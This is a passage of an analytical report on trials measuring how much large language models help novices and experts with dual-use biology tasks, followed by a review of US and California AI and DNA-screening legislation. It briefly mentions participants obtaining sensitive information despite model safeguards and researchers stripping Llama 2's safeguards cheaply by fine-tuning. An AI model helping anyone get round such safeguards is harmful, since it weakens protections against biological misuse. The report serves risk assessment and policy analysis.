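*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with models from mid-2025. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"), and the study involved no laboratory work. Scale AI and SecureBio ran it, and the acknowledgements list no outside funder. Jason Hausenloy, now CAIS's policy lead, is a co-author.

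The 57 participants were in two groups. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with models or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with access could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

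The table gives average scores on five of the eight tests. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Designing DNA fragments (part of ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
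| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That is slightly misleading. They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), and not the share of right answers, *p*. They also say that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. With those rounded figures the odds ratio is

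(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

which is close to 4.16, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of 0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4. So "about three and a half times as accurate" would be a better summary. It is still a big effect.

The size of the effect is also partly due to how SecureBio wrote the questions. The VCT leaves out anything that non-virologists could answer by searching the web, so novices with only the web were bound to do badly. They scored 5.1%, barely better than guessing. The ratio would have been smaller if the test had kept the easier questions.

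The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The study therefore largely measured whether people would copy down a good answer, and many of them second-guessed it. This is useful to know because an attacker has to make the same choice, but the study is closer to another run of the same tests than to an independent check on them.

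The one clear exception is Long-Form Virology, on which the models gave participants no advantage. Both groups had received the scientific paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read the paper but not do the hard work of searching for it, which would imply that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source.

In the abstract, they give their most quoted safety finding, that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the body of the paper, they say only that these participants gave no *indication* of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because it would include anyone who never mentioned the safeguards.

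Experts seem to benefit as well. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the one OpenAI found in 2024, though Anthropic's assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own model, but a company that wanted to play down the danger would be unlikely to publish this result.

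The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer trial of this kind, run by the AI company Reflection. Novices used either Reflection's own model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, without knowing which model they had. Reflection checked the plans for 14 things that a workable protocol should contain, and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. It's hard to see how the trial could support that conclusion, because comparing two models doesn't show whether either is better than the internet. Reflection also admits that the sample was small and that one participant's result was far from the rest, which are reasons not to draw any conclusion.

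### Does the advice work in a laboratory?

*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiologist at the University of Michigan, as saying that making a pathogen is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Sceptics have long raised this objection to tests of knowledge, but until 2025 there was almost no public data on whether they were right.

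The best data come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

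Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- joining pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus of a kind that gene therapists use
- measuring an amount of RNA

Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

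The models made no detectable difference to the study's main measure, which was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

"No detectable difference" is a weak finding here because so few people in either group succeeded. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated how often novices would succeed. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time.

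The other results favour the models a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and reached significance, but a trial that compares several tasks in several ways is likely to produce a significant result by chance. People with models also succeeded in this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

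The researchers then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to chatbots makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that chatbots make success less likely. The same analysis gives about an 85% chance that chatbots help at all. I read this as a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

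The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. AI companies founded the Forum and would presumably welcome a result that made chatbots look harmless. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. But Hong and colleagues registered their main question before the trial began and finalized their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they had little room to skew the result. They also had help from SecureBio, whose staff have mostly argued that the danger is serious.

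A lack of tacit knowledge may explain some of the poor results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique than to follow a description of it. But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In the DNA task they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's two senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the chatbots and, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

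This makes the result less reassuring, because newer models that make fewer mistakes could help a good deal more if wrong answers were a large part of the problem. Better chatbots would not help much if the only problem were poor lab technique.

A smaller trial gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

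If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also stepped in when people got stuck, which probably helped the internet group catch up. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and argue that such trials should concentrate on how people use the models, since they will rarely be large enough for statistics. They saw an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly tell people to press a red button on machines that had none, and found that o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

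Robots could make some of the manual skill unnecessary. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write instructions for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. In three laboratory checks, the robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high. This is real progress from on-screen tests to laboratory work, but it covers one procedure, and somebody still has to own the robot and supply it with materials.

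### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Run by | Participants | Task | Result with a model, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | RAND | 45, mixed | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | 100 experts and students | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | Biology on a computer | About 17% against 5% |
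| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | 33 experts | Attack plans | 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Los Alamos | 10 novices | One laboratory procedure, two attempts | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Active Site | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |

All of these results can be true at once, mainly because the tasks differ. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying a correct answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the work after getting the answer, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a week of correct steps.

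The results of the 2026 planning trials differ so much from those of 2024 because the models were newer. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used much the same models in the same year, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between their results.

How people used the models may explain part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues saw the biggest benefit in designing DNA fragments, yet Hong and colleagues found that chatbots were unreliable when novices had to choose fragments and materials. The tasks were not identical, but the participants also differed. Those in the computer study could program, and some had experience of testing language models. Those in the laboratory study had four hours of training, and 40% of the ones with models never uploaded a picture. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells.

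Small samples explain some of the rest. A 1.4-fold effect would be undetectable in a trial with ten people and easy to miss in one with 153.

These trials reveal little about the people who may gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts could use AI to move into a neighbouring field. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, for example, was a virologist working with bacteria. Someone like him can already handle equipment and would recognise many of the errors that misled Active Site's undergraduates. No laboratory trial with such people appears to have been published, nor any with a model released in 2026. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

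Results from trials with people will probably keep arriving late. By the time Hong and colleagues published, the models they had tested were at least six months old. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models refuse dangerous requests, argues that trials with people are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. I agree, and that is a good reason to keep using written tests. It would be sensible to also run a large trial every year or so to work out what the scores mean in practice.

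### From a laboratory to an attack

Even a novice who completed all of Active Site's tasks would still be far from having a weapon. The staff provided the laboratory and materials, the tasks were separate exercises, and participants didn't have to hide their work or release anything.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the argument with arithmetic. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is

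0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. She concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. Making one step certain, for example, would only raise the total to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic looks worse if a chatbot helps a little with everything. Suppose it makes each step 1.4 times as likely to work, roughly the estimate from the laboratory trial. Each step then has a 70% chance, and

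0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082

which is about ten times the original figure. So a modest benefit at each step could become a large one over a long chain. There is no sign of this in the trial, however. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1.32, where compounding would give 1.4³ ≈ 2.7, and their interval again includes no effect. Real steps also aren't independent coin tosses, because people can try again, and someone who is good at one is likely to be good at the next.

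In 2024, Peppin and colleagues made the general case for looking at every stage of an attack. They argued that information matters mainly at an early stage, and that no study had connected better information to success at later stages. This was a large part of why they saw no immediate risk from the models of the time. A US national commission on biotechnology had said much the same in January of that year.

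Two years later, their description of the gap is still accurate, but their conclusion about current models is out of date. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes models that outperform experts at laboratory troubleshooting. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training. But Hong and colleagues cite the same report for the point that researchers have hardly studied whether models that score well on tests make people better at laboratory work.

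Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence showed an increase in risk, and found that it didn't. The companies asked whether the evidence ruled out an increase, and by 2025 it no longer did. The companies' question seems more useful for deciding on safeguards, because a pandemic could do so much harm, though Peppin and colleagues' question is better for judging what anyone can claim to know.

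Finally, an attack requires someone who wants to carry it out. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make people want to use a biological weapon. People who want to use one rarely have the skills, and a chatbot could matter most by giving those skills to them. No trial can measure that effect, because researchers could not ethically recruit people who want to carry out an attack.

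Biological attacks are so rare that a few years without a known AI-assisted attack are only weak evidence that AI hasn't made them more likely. Suppose serious attacks happened on average once every 25 years before chatbots. The chance of seeing none in four years would be about 85%. If chatbots had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 73%.

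## What have these groups asked lawmakers to do?

AI-safety nonprofits have backed two main kinds of law on weapons misuse. One puts duties on companies that build AI models, and the other on companies that sell synthetic DNA. California and New York have passed modest laws on AI developers. Congress had passed neither kind by mid-November 2026, although the DNA proposals have unusually broad support. CAIS's biggest legislative effort was SB 1047, a California bill on AI developers, while Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned for DNA screening.

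| Where the proposal acts | What it would require | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting by AI developers | Companies test for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans or report incidents | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Review before release | A government office examines the most powerful models first | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
| Open-weight models | Developers take some responsibility for copies that others modify | SB 1047, in part |
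| Gene synthesis screening | DNA suppliers check orders and customers | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act |

None of these bills would ban open-weight models. Screening DNA orders is the only one of the four approaches that works regardless of which AI model an attacker used, including one downloaded years earlier. It doesn't stop someone who obtains a natural sample of a pathogen, because they don't need to order its DNA.

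### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The CAIS Action Fund was one of its three sponsors, along with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to develop it and campaigns for it, so sponsoring the bill was a much bigger commitment than endorsing it.

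The bill's final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

The bill's definition of critical harm began with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, but it didn't specify how many casualties that meant. It then listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity.

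The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model. This is close to the idea of uplift, because the definition depends on what the model adds. A high WMDP score would have proved little under this rule, since much of what the test covers is in published papers. The VCT, which came out the following year, would have been more relevant, because SecureBio designed it to be hard to answer with a web search.

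If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

### Objections and the veto

Developers of open-weight models worried most about the shutdown requirement and about responsibility for modified copies. Nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener addressed the shutdown problem fairly well by limiting the requirement to copies the developer still controlled.

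The second worry was harder to answer. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training, and used enough computing power, would have become responsible for the resulting model. Below those thresholds, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what the modified model might do. Gopal and colleagues had removed Llama 2's safeguards for about $200, so a company such as Meta would have had to plan for that kind of tampering. EleutherAI's filtered models, which might have given such a company one practical way to prepare for it, did not appear until 2025.

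Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and small developers who rely on open models. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm and a leading opponent of the bill, had invested in her company. Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, wanted legislators to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

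Scientists were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it, and Elon Musk backed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Critics had a good case about existing models, since the RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 had found no significant benefit to people planning a biological attack. But the bill's thresholds were meant mainly for the next generation of models, and the trials provided little evidence about those.

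CAIS also created an avoidable conflict of interest during the campaign, when Hendrycks helped launch Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing for AI models. Critics pointed out that a law requiring audits could bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake, which removed the financial conflict, but opponents had already used it in their arguments.

The legislature passed the bill comfortably, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He thought smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous.

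Newsom's objection was about AI in general, but it is especially strong in biology. Biological design tools are often far smaller than chatbots, and Biden's 2023 executive order had set a lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for these models, so it would have missed most biological design tools.

### What survived in later state laws

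Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on what to do instead. Their June 2025 report helped shape Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had backed the earlier bill under slightly different names, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53.

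SB 53, the California transparency law that xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with, kept SB 1047's attention to weapons but used a more exact definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As in SB 1047, information that is publicly available elsewhere does not count.

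| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons harm | Mass casualties, no number given | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | Not required |
| Shutdown ability | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
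| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these companies release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law protects employees who raise concerns and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

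These rules make it easier to find out what a company is doing, but they let the company decide how much danger is acceptable. For example, a developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the law doesn't require those thresholds to be numerical. That may be why xAI felt able to drop its numerical limits in June 2026. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether releasing a model was reasonable.

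The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, also campaigned for it partly on biology. In July 2025, after the bill had passed both houses, they issued a press release with bioweapons in the headline, citing Sam Altman's remark that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). The bill required the largest AI companies to have safety protocols for severe risks, including automated crime and help with bioweapons.

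Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, which brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

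### Two federal bills that lapsed

The AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act was a much smaller request. Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it in July 2023. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists the House sponsors as Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican. The bill directed the health department's preparedness office to study how AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons, and to report its findings. According to Burgan, writing for the technology site MeriTalk, a companion bill would have given the department 180 days to produce a strategy for dealing with such threats.

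Neither bill put duties on AI companies. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, from the Office of Senator Markey, lists four endorsers of the risk-assessment bill, and none is an AI-safety nonprofit. Two are established biosecurity organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The others are the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation, and the Federation of American Scientists.

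The Senate version went to committee the day after it was announced and had not moved by the following May, according to ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A month later, Markey and Budd reintroduced the companion bill, which *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), from Senator Budd's office, describes as a plan for responding to the misuse of AI.

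The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, released in December 2024 by five senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney, was far more ambitious. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test the most powerful models for extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks before companies could deploy them. The bill also included rules to protect advanced models from foreign hackers.

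Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a major step forward", according to MacKenzie's report for the organisation, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. He did not formally endorse the bill and described it as a starting point for the next Congress. That was realistic, since the old Congress had about two weeks left and Romney was retiring. The bill lapsed.

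### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the main bill on gene synthesis screening in January 2026. Eshoo and Markey's Securing Gene Synthesis Act had already proposed mandatory screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says voluntary screening is not enough because, in recent tests, several US companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

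U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. They would work roughly like this:

1. The department draws up a list of "sequences of concern", with a fast procedure for adding new ones.
2. Suppliers compare every order with the list and check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. The rules also cover companies that sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.
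3. Suppliers share information about suspicious orders in a way that protects customers' privacy. This is meant to catch split orders, in which somebody buys a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces from different companies.
4. Auditors test suppliers at random by posing as customers with bad intentions.
5. Companies that fail get a grace period. After that, the Attorney General can sue for up to $750,000, or $500,000 in the case of an individual.

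Under the bill, universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and the department could exempt clearly harmless products from the customer checks. Anyone with federal funding would have to buy only from suppliers that follow the rules. The bill would also create a testing ground for new biosecurity tools and order a 90-day review of how federal agencies divide responsibility for biosecurity.

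The bill puts no duties on AI developers and never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Its section on lawsuits refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, which is easy to fix but suggests that the drafting was unfinished.

Another serious gap is that S. 3741 covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American supplier could still send an unscreened order abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the international effect, suggesting that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt the US rules without a treaty. That would not help with suppliers who never sell to Americans.

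Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on the day Senators Cotton and Klobuchar announced it. Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* quotes Carson's complaint that there were "virtually no binding federal standards" to stop people from designing pathogens with AI and ordering the DNA by post. The senators' list of supporters in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026) includes a national commission on biotechnology, a research consortium and four companies, but not Americans for Responsible Innovation or any other AI-safety nonprofit. Biosecurity organisations backed the bill separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative formally endorsed it in *NTI Endorses Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, and the Johns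 Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the senators for standards that many leading companies already follow.

### Do the rules mainly suit big suppliers?

Companies rarely ask for regulation, and when they do, one possible reason is that it hurts their smaller competitors. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, the economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, among the main difficulties for screening policy.

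Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, gives a less cynical reason for requiring companies to screen orders. Screening costs money and delays orders, he writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that does it. He also warns that current software mostly compares orders with known pathogens and toxins, and may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different while keeping its dangerous function. Because a law that only required today's software would go out of date, he wants better technology as well as a mandate.

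Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform rules would make capture less likely. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Franz works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar return in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how likely an attack is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood.

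These groups have a stronger case on competition. Free software such as SecureDNA makes it cheaper for small suppliers to comply with screening rules, and an open standard lets suppliers choose their own tools. Regulatory capture would be a greater concern if the Commerce Department approved only a few expensive products, or if big companies effectively wrote the list of sequences to screen for. S. 3741 reduces that risk somewhat by requiring the department to consult academics as well as industry.

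### The June 2026 letter

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two main organisers, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, neither of which is an AI-safety nonprofit. Fortune (2026) describes the Institute for Progress as nonpartisan and the Foundation for American Innovation as a conservative-leaning think tank.

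The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed. So did the chief executives of two DNA suppliers and Alexandr Wang, who was by then at Meta and whose former company had built WMDP with CAIS. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) counted 69 signatories that week, and others signed later. Signatories included people who usually disagree about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

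AI-safety nonprofits had a small part in it. Aviya Skowron, EleutherAI's head of policy, signed, and Kevin Esvelt and, in the later list, Ben Mueller represented SecureBio. Nobody on the published list gives an affiliation with CAIS or Americans for Responsible Innovation.

CAIS's work may still have contributed to the argument. The letter's signatories state that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, which fairly describes the VCT results. The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI, because scientists had made it for decades.

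Later accounts were somewhat less careful. Semafor reported that the executives wanted laws to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, which sounds like regulation of AI. Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff quoted the signatories' warning that knowledge barriers might erode in a letter to the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He added that AI can now develop synthetic nucleic acid. That claim blurs the difference between designing a sequence and making the physical molecule, and screening takes place between those two steps.

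The letter's signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a pathogen back to its buyer even if the order had looked harmless. S. 3741 does not explicitly require this, though its audits would be hard to carry out without some records.

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Mint that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". It would also cost the AI companies little, since others would do the work and pay any fines. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have put the duties on developers, but its chief executive signed on to this proposal. Screening may still be a good idea, but a company's signature is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own models.

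### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

The letter asked Congress to act during its current session, and Congress did so only in part. In July the House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill concerns technical standards and would not require screening. H.R. 10197, a House bill on gene synthesis security, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Legis1 reports that members of a House group on biotechnology said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year.

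The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the policy's enforcement, which includes loss of funding for up to five years, but points out that private laboratories and individuals are exempt.

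Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the White House in 2025 to avoid that exemption. The next president can also change an executive policy of this kind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in 2027.

| Federal bill | Status in December 2026 | Known support from AI-safety nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | None on the sponsors' list |
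| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Not law by mid-November; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted | Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it |

### Endorsement, influence and lobbying records

CAIS clearly influenced SB 1047, because its Action Fund was a sponsor. There is no comparable evidence for any of the federal bills. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces S. 3741 partly to recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an official body that advises Congress. The bill cites the commission's work, along with studies by the Government Accountability Office and several presidential administrations.

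Americans for Responsible Innovation may have had some influence too. It published *Competitive Compliance* on 28 January 2026, a day before the senators introduced the bill, so it probably knew a bill was coming. But many others, including the DNA companies, were already asking for the same rules, so the matching recommendation doesn't show that the group influenced the senators.

Lobbying records are not enough to show what these groups have asked lawmakers to do. Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which parts of government they contacted, but not which side they took or what wording they wanted. They report one spending total for all subjects, so even the Action Fund's complete filings would not show how much it spent on biology.

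The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's public priorities suggest that it now does little lobbying on biological and chemical misuse. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begins with American chip manufacturing and the danger of relying on Taiwan. When the fund joined a Senate-led campaign to speed up American science, *Joining the ASAP Coalition* mentioned biosecurity as one of the problems AI could help to solve, but not the danger that AI might make it worse.

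These groups are also small by Washington standards. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's main trade association, reported spending $2.36 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1. That is more than three times the Action Fund's revenue in its first year. The association lobbied on matters such as government spending, antitrust and foreign investment, not against screening, but an AI-safety nonprofit promoting a biosecurity bill still has to compete with that lobbying for lawmakers' attention.

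## How do biosecurity experts receive these groups?

Biosecurity experts have said a lot in public about AI and biological weapons, but very little about AI-safety nonprofits. Many share the nonprofits' concern, and some well-known experts want similar safeguards. Others think people in AI safety exaggerate how much a chatbot can help an attacker. Hardly any experts seem to have published a judgement of CAIS, so agreement with its warnings doesn't necessarily mean support for the organization.

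### Opinions about the nonprofits themselves

The clearest praise is for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera calls it one of only a handful of attempts to test practical knowledge that goes well beyond textbooks, though she leaves open whether it predicts what people can do in a laboratory. *Bio hazards* (2026), a news article that Hindustan Times also ran, reports that VCT results influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards. CAIS helped build the test, but both writers credit only SecureBio.

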